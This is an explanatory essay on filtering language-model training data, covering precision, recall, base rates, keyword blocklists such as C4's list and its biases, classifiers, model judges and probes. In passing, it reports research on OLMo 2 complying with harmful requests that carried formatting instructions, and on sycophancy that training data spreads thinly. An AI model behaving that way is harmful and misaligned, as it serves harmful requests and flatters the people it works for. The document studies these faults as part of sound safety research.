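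For a rare behaviour, the correction can require more labelling than it saves. To estimate a base rate of 0.2% to within a quarter of its value, a developer would need more than 170,000 labelled acceptable responses to measure a 1% false-positive rate precisely enough. Estimating the base rate directly would take 30,700 labelled responses. The correction makes more sense when the false-positive rate is well below the base rate, or when one set of validation labels can serve for many batches of similar data. The batches must be similar because, as Edwards and colleagues stress, the error rates have to carry over to the data under study.

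Labellers' mistakes can also inflate a base rate. The expert in the earlier example marked 108 items when only 10 were cases. Reading every apparent case a second time removes most of this inflation, and it takes little work because there are so few of them.

### Screening where the cases are

Behaviours are seldom spread evenly across a corpus. For example, 66.7% of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from the 2.5% of its responses that used the "Nerdy" personality. A developer who knows where a behaviour is concentrated can screen that part of the data separately from the rest.

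Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the 2,000 cases in our million responses divide in the same proportions. The 25,000 Nerdy responses would then contain 1,334 cases, a base rate of 5.3%, and the other 975,000 would contain 666, a base rate of 0.07%. The filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate gives:

| Group | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nerdy | 1,267 | 237 | 84% |
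| Everything else | 633 | 9,743 | 6% |
| Both | 1,900 | 9,980 | 16% |

Screening only the Nerdy responses would catch 63% of all cases and delete 237 good responses instead of 9,980. The developer could use a stricter filter on the other responses to catch the remaining third, or decide that catching those cases isn't worth the good responses that would be lost.

The overall precision of 16% describes neither group. Huang and colleagues' pooled results have the same problem. Overall, 59% of detections were false, but one set had no false detections and another had mostly false ones. Precision is therefore worth reporting separately for each large source in a corpus.

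OpenAI's percentages describe ChatGPT's live traffic, but the concentration in its training data could be different. The example also assumes that the filter makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups. A personality meant to be playful probably produces more acceptable mentions of goblins too, so the false-positive rate among Nerdy responses could be higher than 1%.

### The lawyers who thought they had found 75%

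People who use a search or a filter see what it returns, but rarely see what it missed. The classic demonstration is Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985). It tested STAIRS, an IBM full-text search program, on just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) from a real lawsuit.

Two lawyers for the defence wrote requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned these into keyword searches, and the lawyers judged the results. If a lawyer wasn't satisfied, the paralegal revised the search. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had met that standard.

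Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be impractically large. Instead, they picked out parts of the unretrieved collection that seemed likely to contain relevant documents and drew random samples from those. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that their own searches had not retrieved them.

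Over the 40 requests measured, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. The best search found 78.7% of the relevant documents and the worst found 2.8%. These recall figures are upper limits, because the unsampled parts of the corpus may have contained more relevant documents.

The searches failed because people wrote about the same thing in unpredictable ways. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the relevant names. Critics of the people involved used that word, but those who might have been to blame preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everybody knew why they were there. For another request, the original search used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that turned up relevant documents. They also spent more than 40 hours tracing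 other names for one technical system. They found four, including "wire warp" and "Roman circle method", and stopped only because they ran out of time.

Recall was not much better when the lawyers did the searching themselves. On five requests they averaged 15.2%, against 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference small enough to be chance. The lawyers judged relevance carefully, giving almost perfectly consistent verdicts when they unknowingly saw the same documents again. They could easily recognise a relevant document but could not predict its wording.

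STAIRS is now very old, and a modern classifier depends less on exact words, but the mistake about recall is still easy to make. A developer who reads a few hundred flagged responses and finds them convincingly bad has checked the filter's precision but learned nothing about the cases it let through.

### Estimating recall

To estimate recall, a developer has to label unflagged text. Let $T$ be the number of correct flags, which a labelled sample of the flagged items provides. Let $U$ be the number of unflagged items and $m$ the share of them that are cases. Then

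$$\text{recall} = \frac{T}{T + mU}$$

The filter with the 1% false-positive rate has 1,900 correct flags and leaves 988,120 responses unflagged. Suppose the developer labels 3,000 of these at random and finds no cases. The estimate of recall is then 100%, but the developer can only conclude with 95% confidence that recall is above about 66%. If one unflagged response in 1,000 were a case, a sample of 3,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time, so the upper limit on $m$ is about 0.1%. (In general, when $n$ labels turn up zero cases, the upper limit is about $3/n$.) At that limit, the filter would have missed 988 cases, and recall would be 1,900 out of 2,888, or 66%.

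Proving that recall exceeds 90% would require checking about 14,000 unflagged responses and finding no cases among them. Even a filter whose true recall was 95% would pass that test only about a quarter of the time, because it would have missed 100 cases and the sample would usually include at least one of them.

In a small audit, a single missed case can also change the recall estimate a lot. With a true recall of 95% and 3,000 labels, the developer finds no missed cases about 74% of the time and estimates recall at 100%. Finding one lowers the estimate to 85%, so no result can give an estimate of 95%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) notes that the usual estimator is also biased, meaning that its average over many samples differs from the true recall. Reporting a range reflects the uncertainty better than reporting a single figure.

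Sampling the unflagged text by score also helps here, because missed cases often score just below the threshold. The developer can label a larger share of the text in that range and a smaller share elsewhere, but should still label some low-scoring text, since any case the filter completely failed to recognise will have a low score.

Even this can be discouraging when the target is very rare. *DEMUN* (2026) describes a search for printed and handwritten music in large collections of scanned pages. Its first filter processed 4 million images and flagged about 100,000, of which about 1,500 contained music. The false-positive rate was only 2.5%, but precision was 1.5%. The filter was still useful, because music appeared on only about one page in 2,600 before filtering and a second filter would check the flagged pages. However, finding no music in a sample of 3,000 unflagged pages would guarantee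 a recall of only about 28%.

Two further methods avoid some of this labelling.

A developer can estimate recall by planting known cases in the corpus before the filter runs, counting how many it flags, and then removing them. If the filter flags 190 out of 200, its recall on cases of that kind is about 95%, with a margin of a few points. Nobody has to read unflagged text, and the method also tests the rest of the software, including whether it splits long documents in the wrong place. But planted cases may be easier to find than real ones, because someone has to write or choose them. If the lawyers using STAIRS had planted test documents about the accident, those documents would probably have contained the word "accident", and STAIRS would have found them all. Real examples that users have complained about are better, as long as nobody used them to build the filter.

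A second filter that works in a different way can help estimate the first filter's recall. If the second filter catches 1,600 true cases and the first caught 1,520 of those, the first filter's recall is about 95%. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by counting how many animals in a second catch already carry a mark from the first.

This only works if the two filters make independent mistakes. Suppose the corpus contains another 2,000 cases phrased too indirectly for either filter to detect. Every count in the comparison stays the same and estimated recall is still 95%, but the first filter has caught only 1,900 of 4,000 cases, or 47.5%. *DEMUN* used a version of this check, retraining its first filter from different random starting points. Each new version missed 1% to 2% of the 1,507 pages of music already found. The paper describes this as only the non-systematic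 part of the misses. Two copies of a model trained on the same data tend to miss the same cases. A keyword filter and a model judge would make a better pair, although both could still miss a case that is phrased indirectly enough.

### Misleading test sets

Because cases are so rare, developers usually test filters on smaller sets that contain many cases. Such a set can measure recall reasonably well if its cases resemble the real ones, but the precision measured on it is almost meaningless because precision depends on the base rate. On a set where half the responses are cases, the filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 99%. In the million responses with a 0.2% base rate, its precision is 16%.

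Bayes' rule can convert one figure to the other, but only if the test contained enough acceptable items to measure the false-positive rate. If a filter raises no false alarms on 500 acceptable responses, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, by the rule for zero findings. At that rate, its precision in the million responses would be 24%.

Hard negatives distort the results in the opposite direction. These are acceptable items chosen because they resemble cases, such as sincere reassurance in a test for empty reassurance. They are useful for finding what confuses a filter. Suppose such lookalikes make up 1% of the acceptable text in the corpus, and the filter flags 30% of them and 0.1% of everything else. Its false-positive rate on the corpus is then 0.4%, for a precision of 32%. A test that used only lookalikes would give a false-positive rate of 30% and a precision below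 1%.

Both distortions can occur in one test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a blocklist for dangerous biology on a test set that was 36% cases, with many ordinary biology papers among the rest. The reported precision of 44% and recall of 98% imply that the blocklist flagged about 80% of the test set, but it flagged only 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Its false-positive rate was therefore far lower on the pretraining data than in the test. Its precision on that data could have been higher or lower than 44%, depending on how rare dangerous biology is there.

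Comparing scores between parts of a test set is just as risky. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) describes a test in which a program decides whether two company names belong to the same corporate group. In one part of the test 97.3% of the pairs did, and in another 10.2%. The usual summary score, $F_1$, combines precision and recall into one number. A program that answered "yes" to every pair would get an $F_1$ of 98.6 out of 100 on the first part and 18.5 on the second, though it does the same thing on both. The paper therefore reports only recall for each part, and gives precision for the test as a whole.

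Artificial test cases may also differ from real documents. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had no labelled documents about weapons of mass destruction, so they asked language models to write harmful and harmless ones. A large model given a written definition scored best on these, with an $F_1$ of 0.96, just ahead of a small fine-tuned classifier with 0.94. But when they used the large model to check the classifier's flags in a real pretraining corpus, the combined filter did not reduce the trained model's dangerous knowledge, while the classifier alone did. The researchers suggest that the real documents may have differed from the synthetic ones. That is only a guess, but the synthetic scores did not predict which filter would work better on the real corpus.

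Even a representative test can mislead if it reports the wrong measure. Accuracy, the share of all items that a filter gets right, is nearly useless when unwanted items are rare. Wei and colleagues built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on the 1.7 million comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but a filter that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of 94.1%. The keyword filter's precision was 58%, and it missed two thirds of the toxic comments.

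The ROC curve, a common way to show a classifier's performance at every threshold, plots recall against the false-positive rate. When the cases are rare, the important differences are confined to the far left of the plot. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% covers less than a hundredth of the horizontal axis, but in the million responses it cuts precision from 66% to 16%. A precision-recall curve makes that drop easy to see because it plots precision against recall. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, two detectors had thresholds that looked about equally strict, but their false-positive rates were 36% and 0.27%. When 2% of the items were real events, their precision was 5% and 88% respectively.

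The precision-recall curve has to use the base rate of the real corpus. If unwanted cases make up a larger share of the test set than of the corpus, the developer can keep the recall and false-positive rate measured at each threshold and recalculate precision with Bayes' rule, provided that the acceptable items in the test set are representative of those in the corpus.

### What developers disclose

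Developers of the leading models publish little that would let an outsider do these calculations. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) states that its measures against illegal content may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with a list of known ones. It also mentions filtering for quality and safety, but gives no precision, recall or error rate for any of these filters, and no base rate for what they are supposed to remove.

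Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, gives detailed results for many tests of the finished model. Its section on training data and process lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's filtering methods but gives no accuracy figures.

Research publications give more information. O'Brien and colleagues report the precision and recall of their blocklist, and describe the test set in enough detail to show why neither figure can be applied directly to the web. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic read samples of the text their classifier flagged and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. They don't give a percentage or report looking for text the classifier missed.

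The EU's Digital Services Act already requires more of social media platforms. Those that moderate content automatically have to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their systems. Wei and colleagues object that this is too vague, since a platform could satisfy it by reporting 95% accuracy, like that of their ten-keyword filter. They argue that it should be read as requiring platforms to report precision and recall. In the summary for GPT-6 Astra, the corresponding entry on illegal content requires only a "general description of measures taken".

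## Filtering by keyword

The ten-keyword filter that Wei and colleagues tested missed two thirds of the toxic comments. Developers still use keyword filters, mostly because they take little compute, even on billions of pages. A program can check a page against thousands of words much faster than a classifier can score it. The rules are also easy to inspect. Anyone can read a blocklist, find the word that removed a particular page, and take that word off the list.

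### Building a blocklist

A developer usually starts with words from known cases and has to decide which ones to keep. For each word, they can measure the share of cases and the share of acceptable items that contain it. These are the recall and false-positive rate of a filter that uses only that word, and its precision can be calculated from them and the base rate with Bayes' rule. If the base rate is 0.2%, a word that appears in 30% of cases and 0.1% of acceptable items has a precision of 38%. A rarer word that appears in only 2% of cases and 0.001% of acceptable items has a precision of 80%. Ranking words by precision alone therefore tends to produce a long list of rare words that together still miss many cases.

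*EGS* (2026), a safety system for educational chatbots, ranked candidate terms by a risk score and tried keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The top 5% gave the best $F_1$, so it became the starting list. The developers then removed or down-weighted terms that often appear in ordinary school questions. "Hate speech" can score as high-risk, for example, but a pupil may want to know how it differs from free speech. Experts also added dangerous expressions that the ranking had missed, and the final list had 350 terms.

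The developer must also choose how to match the words. A substring match looks for the letters anywhere, so "goblin" also catches "goblins" and "hobgoblin". Substring filters for rude words are known to block harmless text, such as the name of the English town of Scunthorpe. Whole-word matching avoids that problem but misses plurals and compounds, unless the developer lists them or writes a pattern that allows for different endings. *FLUX* (2026), a web corpus, checks web addresses against one list of words that must have separators around them and another of words that can appear anywhere in the address. Its filter also uses a third list of weaker terms, and rejects a page for these only if its address contains two of them.

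A filter can also require several hits in the text itself. Suppose each word of an acceptable page has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on the blocklist. The probability that a page of $n$ words contains at least one listed word is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

A rule that removes any document with at least one hit would remove about 4% of 400-word pages but 63% of 10,000-word documents, so many long documents would be removed just for being long. Requiring two hits cuts these figures to about 0.08% and 26%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because a page that uses a word once is likely to use it again. Requiring two different words reduces this problem.

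A density rule divides the number of hits by the length of the document, so it treats long and short documents more evenly. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists one such measure, the "flagged word ratio", among the rules that developers adopted after C4. However, a density rule can miss one very bad paragraph in a long, otherwise harmless document.

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, searched 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl for a list of hateful terms. They found at least one hit on 17.8% of pages, at least three on 6.4%, and at least ten on 1.2%. They counted a page as hateful only if it had at least three hits, because word lists produce many false positives. Two classifiers flagged similar shares of pages, 5.2% and 4.0%, but the three methods found different kinds of content. The word list picked up slurs. One classifier also found debates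 about racial supremacy, and many of the pages the other flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

Requiring more hits per page seemed to improve precision more for sexual terms than for hateful ones. Luccioni and Viviano also divided the pages into thirds by how predictable their text was to a language model trained on high-quality writing, a common measure of quality. Pages with at least one sexual term were about twice as common in the worst third as in the best, and pages with at least ten were 25 times as common. For hateful terms, the ratio rose only from 0.9 to 1.5. A page full of sexual terms is probably from a porn site, whereas hateful terms appear in many kinds of writing, including writing about hatred. This is only indirect evidence about precision, because a low-quality page isn't necessarily a case.

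### Innocent words and disguised ones

Many wrong flags come from words with several meanings. *Fietje* (2024), a Dutch language model, used a list that included "zak", which can be an insult but usually means a bag or a pocket. A single occurrence removed the whole document. The developers knew the list was too strict but accepted the losses because they were giving an existing model extra training on high-quality text, not training one from scratch. They planned to add classifiers or other measures later.

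Quotation is another common cause of false positives. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives examples of sentences that contain words from common blocklists. One reports what a radio "shock jock" told a man he took to be gay, and another describes the urge to shout an obscenity after two weeks with the in-laws. The problem is more serious in medical and legal writing, because it is hard to write a ruling in a rape case without using the word "rape".

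Other cases get through because the listed word is missing or disguised. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found obscenities in C4 that had survived its word list because the writer had respelled them or replaced some letters with asterisks. Paraphrase is harder to deal with. In tests reported in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad got past two word lists and two classifiers. The lawyers who used STAIRS had a similar problem when the people they were investigating wrote "unfortunate situation" instead of "accident".

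A list also works only in its own language. An English blocklist misses German obscenities and may flag the German word "dick", which means "thick". Translating the list doesn't entirely solve this, because the translated words have other meanings too.

### The C4 "bad words" list

The best-known blocklist in AI is *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, which began at Shutterstock, a company that sells stock images. Shutterstock used the list to filter its autocomplete and recommendations. The company chose words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and it admits that the answer is subjective. The list has versions in many languages.

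In 2019 a team at Google used the English list to build C4. The list had over 400 words, according to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. The team removed any page that contained any word on the list (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019). This was a much harsher use than the original one, autocomplete, where an overcautious list does little harm because users can still type a word that isn't suggested.

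*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares recreations of C4 made with and without the word list. The list reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (about 8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (about 21%). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times as many as those that stayed. This is expected when a single listed word is enough to remove a document, because longer documents are more likely to contain one.

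They then grouped 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming or infant care. The 31% isn't the list's precision, because some of the other clusters contained hate speech, which the list was also supposed to remove. But the list clearly removed a lot of useful text. It also affected the vocabulary of T5, the model that Google trained on C4. T5 uses word pieces learned from the cleaned corpus, so it splits "sex" into "s" and "ex".

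The filter also removed text about some groups of people more often than others. Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 word patterns that refer to identities, and found that mentions of sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal. In a sample of 50 removed documents, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled documents may well have deserved removal, but the filter also removed ordinary writing about gay people, so a model trained on the remaining text would learn from less of it.

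To compare dialects, Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on tweets and US census data to give each document its most likely variety of English:

| Variety of English | Share of documents removed |
|---|---:|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

These labels are unreliable. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to check documents that the same model had labelled as that dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents where the model was least confident, but in only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of musicians. Some of the 42% may therefore have been spam, whose removal does little harm. However, Deas and colleagues also used a separate tool to look for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as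 the "be" in "he be driving", and all of them were less frequent after filtering. The list probably removed a larger share of African American English than of other writing, but the exact ratio is doubtful.

The list also missed many unwanted texts. The same annotators judged 29% of the texts in the dialect in the filtered version of C4 to be inappropriate for a language model to produce, although they often disagreed about which ones.

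Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues looked at the Shutterstock list again in 2026, along with another word list and two classifiers. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, the Shutterstock list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. These percentages leave out every sentence that no filter flagged, so they don't give the list's removal rate across the web.

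Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The implied precision of under 12% is uncertain because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and because the students often disagreed with each other (kappa = 0.46).

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists when building a corpus from the web. That seems too strong as a rule for every purpose, but it is hard to disagree with for C4. An advantage of keyword filters is that outsiders can check their effects if the list is public. C4's list was, so Dodge and colleagues could rebuild the corpus without it and see exactly what it had removed.

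### What newer corpora do

Many recent open corpora use classifiers instead of keyword lists. *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, scores documents in nine languages and removes the most toxic 5% in each. This avoids writing nine blocklists, but it removes 5% even from a language with very little toxic text. If only 1% of a language's documents were toxic, precision could not exceed 20%.

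*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, sets its filters separately for each source. It applies a toxicity threshold to web pages and court judgments but not to scientific papers. *Common Corpus* (2025) uses a classifier called Celadon, designed for old books and bad scans, which contain spellings that most word lists would miss. Celadon scores 100,000 samples in five minutes, compared with 3.4 hours for the language model it was tested against.

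Some recent projects still use word lists. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) applied C4's rule to part of its web data. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model, removes lines that contain certain keywords too often and also uses a blocklist of web addresses. Blocking by address doesn't remove a clinic's site for using a listed word, but it misses objectionable content on unlisted sites.

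The newer filters remove less, but they aren't obviously fairer. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran several filters on web sentences that mention people. The Shutterstock list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the sentences, depending on the person's gender and origin, while three toxicity classifiers removed between 0.1% and 0.9%. The list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men. For one of the classifiers, profanity-check, the ratio was about four to one, while another, Perspective, removed both at nearly equal rates. Deas and colleagues tested 16 more recent model-based filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the mainstream English of white Americans.

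### A goblin filter on ten sentences

The same errors appear when the target is a verbal habit. Suppose a developer wants to remove gratuitous mentions of creatures from SFT data. A case is any response that mentions a creature that the user didn't ask for and the subject doesn't require. The first rule flags a response if it contains "goblin", "gremlin", "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" or "pigeon" as a whole word. These are the tic words OpenAI found. The ten responses below are invented.

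| The user asks about | Response | Case? | First rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slow laptop | A little goblin is eating your memory. | Yes | Flag | Flag |
| A spreadsheet error | Two goblins live in column F: a stray space and a bad date. | Yes | Miss | Flag |
| A tax deadline | Think of the deadline as a troll under a bridge. | Yes | Flag | Miss |
| A broken printer | The printer gremlin strikes again, so reinstall the driver. | Yes | Flag | Flag |
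| A bug in a loop | A mischievous imp keeps adding one to your counter. | Yes | Miss | Miss |
| Pigeons on a balcony | A pigeon often returns to a ledge where it has nested. | No | Flag | Leave |
| A goblin in a board game | The goblin goes first because it rolled higher. | No | Flag | Leave |
| Abuse on social media | Block the troll and keep screenshots. | No | Flag | Leave |
| A maths puzzle | By the pigeonhole principle, two of the 13 share a birth month. | No | Leave | Leave |
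| An idea for a bedtime story | A shy goblin moves into the school library. | No | Flag | Flag |

The first rule flags seven responses, three of which are cases of the unwanted behaviour. Its precision is 43% and its recall is 60%. It misses the spreadsheet goblins because the word "goblins" is plural. It correctly doesn't flag the pigeonhole principle, which a substring match would have flagged.

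The developer now revises the rule to match plurals as well as singulars. The new rule also drops "troll", which too often means an unpleasant person on the internet, and skips any response where the user's message contains a listed word. It flags four responses, three of which are cases, so precision rises to 75%. Recall is still 60%, because matching plurals catches the response about spreadsheet goblins but dropping "troll" misses the one about the tax deadline.

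Adding "imp" would catch a fourth case and raise both precision and recall to 80%. But the developer would be choosing the word after seeing the sentence it is meant to catch, and the next model-written response might mention a kobold or a pixie instead. Only a fresh sample can show whether the change helps. Precision would probably be much lower on a real corpus, where cases are likely to be rarer than the five in ten here.

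Because of the exemption, if a user writes "please stop mentioning goblins" and the assistant makes another goblin joke, the joke stays in the training data. The filter makes the opposite mistake with the bedtime story, removing it because the user never mentioned goblins, even though they belong in the answer. A simple list of creatures can't identify such cases. The developer could exempt every request for a story, but would then have to consider exempting requests about poems, games and fancy-dress parties too.

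Requiring two hits would make things worse, since none of the ten responses contains more than one creature. That rule suits web pages on a harmful subject because they tend to repeat the subject's vocabulary, but a verbal tic may appear only once per response.

### When keywords are enough

Keywords work well when the string itself is the problem. C4's filters also removed pages containing "lorem ipsum", the dummy text that designers use to fill a layout. Almost nobody writes those words for any other reason, except in the occasional article about typesetting, so precision should be high. It should also be high for formatting habits with fixed symbols, such as the asterisks that mark bold text. If a developer wants to remove a word in every context, a keyword filter has perfect precision by definition, because every response that contains the word is unwanted.

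Even when a string is distinctive, whether it makes a good filter depends on what the developer wants to keep. C4's filters removed every page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in computer code and rare in ordinary prose. This was sensible for a corpus of natural English but would be a bad rule for training a model to write software.

Keywords are also useful as a first stage of filtering. For example, O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist for dangerous biology only to pick out documents for a classifier to judge. A blocklist used this way can have low precision, provided that it misses very few unwanted documents.

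Experiments can often tolerate losing harmless text too, if a few missed cases would make their results hard to interpret. The blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, had to catch all 230 known examples of text about misaligned AI while removing less than 10% of the corpus. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) filters more aggressively, using lists of 7 to 45 strings to keep fine-tuning examples away from the behaviours under study. Its list for drunk driving includes "car", "road" and "beer". That list would remove too much harmless text from a general corpus, but researchers who generate their own examples can make more.

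## Filtering by classifier, and by keyword and classifier together

A blocklist treats the word "goblin" the same way wherever it appears, but a classifier uses the surrounding text, so it can learn to keep the word in a game manual and flag it in an answer about tax. Someone has to supply the classifier with labelled examples or a written definition, and most classifiers need far more computing per document than a word search. Developers often compromise by running the classifier only on documents selected by a keyword filter.

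### Word-count classifiers

The cheapest classifiers only count words. A popular one is fastText, which *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) introduced. From labelled examples, it learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each word. To score a document, it averages the vectors of all the words and applies a linear formula to the average. With only two labels, "case" and "acceptable", the calculation reduces to

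$$\text{score} = \sigma\!\left(b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words in the document, $w_i$ is a learned weight for the $i$-th word, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. FastText is therefore much like a blocklist with a positive or negative weight for every word. "Goblin" might count towards classifying a document as a case, and "dungeon" against it. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) concludes that the layer containing the full vectors does not improve accuracy.

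FastText ignores word order, although it can recover a little of it by also counting pairs of neighbouring words. This simplicity makes it so fast that in 2016 it could already train on a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. It is still used in the toxicity classifier that comes with Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. That classifier is one of the four filters that Stranisci and colleagues audited.

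A classifier's weights depend heavily on the kind of text it was trained on. *Perplexed by Quality* (2022) describes a fastText classifier for harmful content that was trained partly on tweets. It classed most of the pages in a gigabyte of web text as harmful. Retraining it on examples closer to web text helped, but it still flagged more than half of the pages, despite very good results on its own test set.

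### Fine-tuned language models

A fine-tuned classifier starts as a language model already trained on a lot of text. Developers give it a new output layer that produces a score, then train it further on labelled examples. It uses the context around a word, so it can learn that "block the troll" is advice about social media and "a troll under a bridge" probably isn't.

These models are usually small enough to run on millions of documents, but they can process only a limited amount of text at once. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used ModernBERT, which can process 8,192 tokens. They split longer documents into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. Like a blocklist that needs only one hit, this rule is more likely to flag long documents.

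Fine-tuning needs many labels, which now often come from a larger model. For HarmFormer, their web-page classifier, Mendu and colleagues had their model judge label 3 million pages. They discarded most of the Safe pages so that the rarer categories made up a larger share of the training set. A classifier learns more easily from this mixture, but its scores will tend to be too high on the full corpus, where those categories are rarer.

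### Model judges

A model judge needs no labelled examples for training, although the developer still needs some to test it. It can read a long definition and the conversation before a response, and it can apply exemptions for fiction or quotation. Its drawback is the price. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a study by Goodfire, a company that researches the internal workings of AI models, GPT-5-mini judged a fine-tuning set of 378,000 items for about $500. Each item was a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response.

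That is about 0.13 cents per item. At that rate, judging all 410 million documents in the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining corpus would cost about $540,000, more than the $476,000 compute contract for all of that project's pretraining runs. Judging a million SFT responses would cost about $1,300. A model judge is therefore usually too expensive for an entire pretraining corpus but affordable for fine-tuning data, where developers are more likely to be looking for a habit.

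Speed also matters less in filtering training data than in a live product, where a user is waiting. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, suggests that a developer might use a classifier with 1 billion parameters for live moderation and one with 27 billion for cleaning data.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The simplest probes apply a linear formula to these numbers, much as fastText does to its word vectors. Unlike word vectors, activations already reflect context, so the probe has less to learn.

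Probes can work with very few examples of the unwanted behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognise spam using 1 to 10 spam emails. Training on all 1,750 available acceptable emails, rather than on equal numbers of spam and acceptable emails, raised recall by about 9 percentage points on average, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The gain was about 3 points on a test for dishonest answers.

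They also had a language model write extra spam. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the language model's style. Spam is easy to detect, however, and a false-positive rate of 1% would still be too high for a very rare behaviour.

Goodfire used a probe to trace a fault in the model OLMo 2. After one stage of fine-tuning, the model complied with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire took 150 such requests and averaged the difference in activations between responses that complied and responses that refused. It then ranked every training item by how closely the difference in activations between the item's preferred and rejected responses matched this average.

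Running the finished probe on all 378,000 items cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method, which estimates how each item would change the model's weights. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked items and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%, more than the gradient method or the model judge did. *Concept Influence* (2026) offers a mathematical reason why such cheap probes can perform as well as costlier methods: they approximate a more compute-intensive calculation of how each training example influences the model.

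The same method was much less useful against sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used it to remove up to 60,000 items, with little effect. They found no openly sycophantic examples in the data and concluded that the cause was spread thinly across the whole set. Even an accurate classifier can't help much if no individual item is bad.

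Probes are cheap only in comparison with very large judges. The model still has to process every item, and in *Drop the Act* (2026) scoring an item with a probe took about 60% as long as a training step. By O'Brien and colleagues' arithmetic, passing a whole pretraining corpus once through the model they were training would take about a quarter of the computing needed for training. A smaller model would cost less, but Tyagi and Heimersheim found that probes on smaller models generally needed more examples. (Classifiers can also score individual tokens, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).)

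### Combining two filters

A staged filter runs a cheap filter on everything and a more accurate one only on what the first flags. Both have to flag an item for it to count as flagged. Let $r_1$ and $f_1$ be the recall and false-positive rate of the first filter, and $r_2$ and $f_2$ those of the second, measured only on items that the first has flagged. Then

$$\text{recall} = r_1 r_2 \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = f_1 f_2$$

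Suppose 2,000 of a million responses show the unwanted behaviour. A blocklist flags 98% of them, but also 8% of the acceptable responses. A classifier is then run on the flagged responses, and it flags 90% of the unwanted ones and 2% of the acceptable ones.

| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocklist alone | 1,960 | 79,840 | 2.4% | 98% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 1,764 | 1,597 | 52% | 88% |

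The classifier runs on 81,800 responses instead of a million. It greatly improves precision, but it cannot recover the 40 cases that the blocklist missed. The 2% figure may be too low, because acceptable responses that contain listed words tend to resemble cases.

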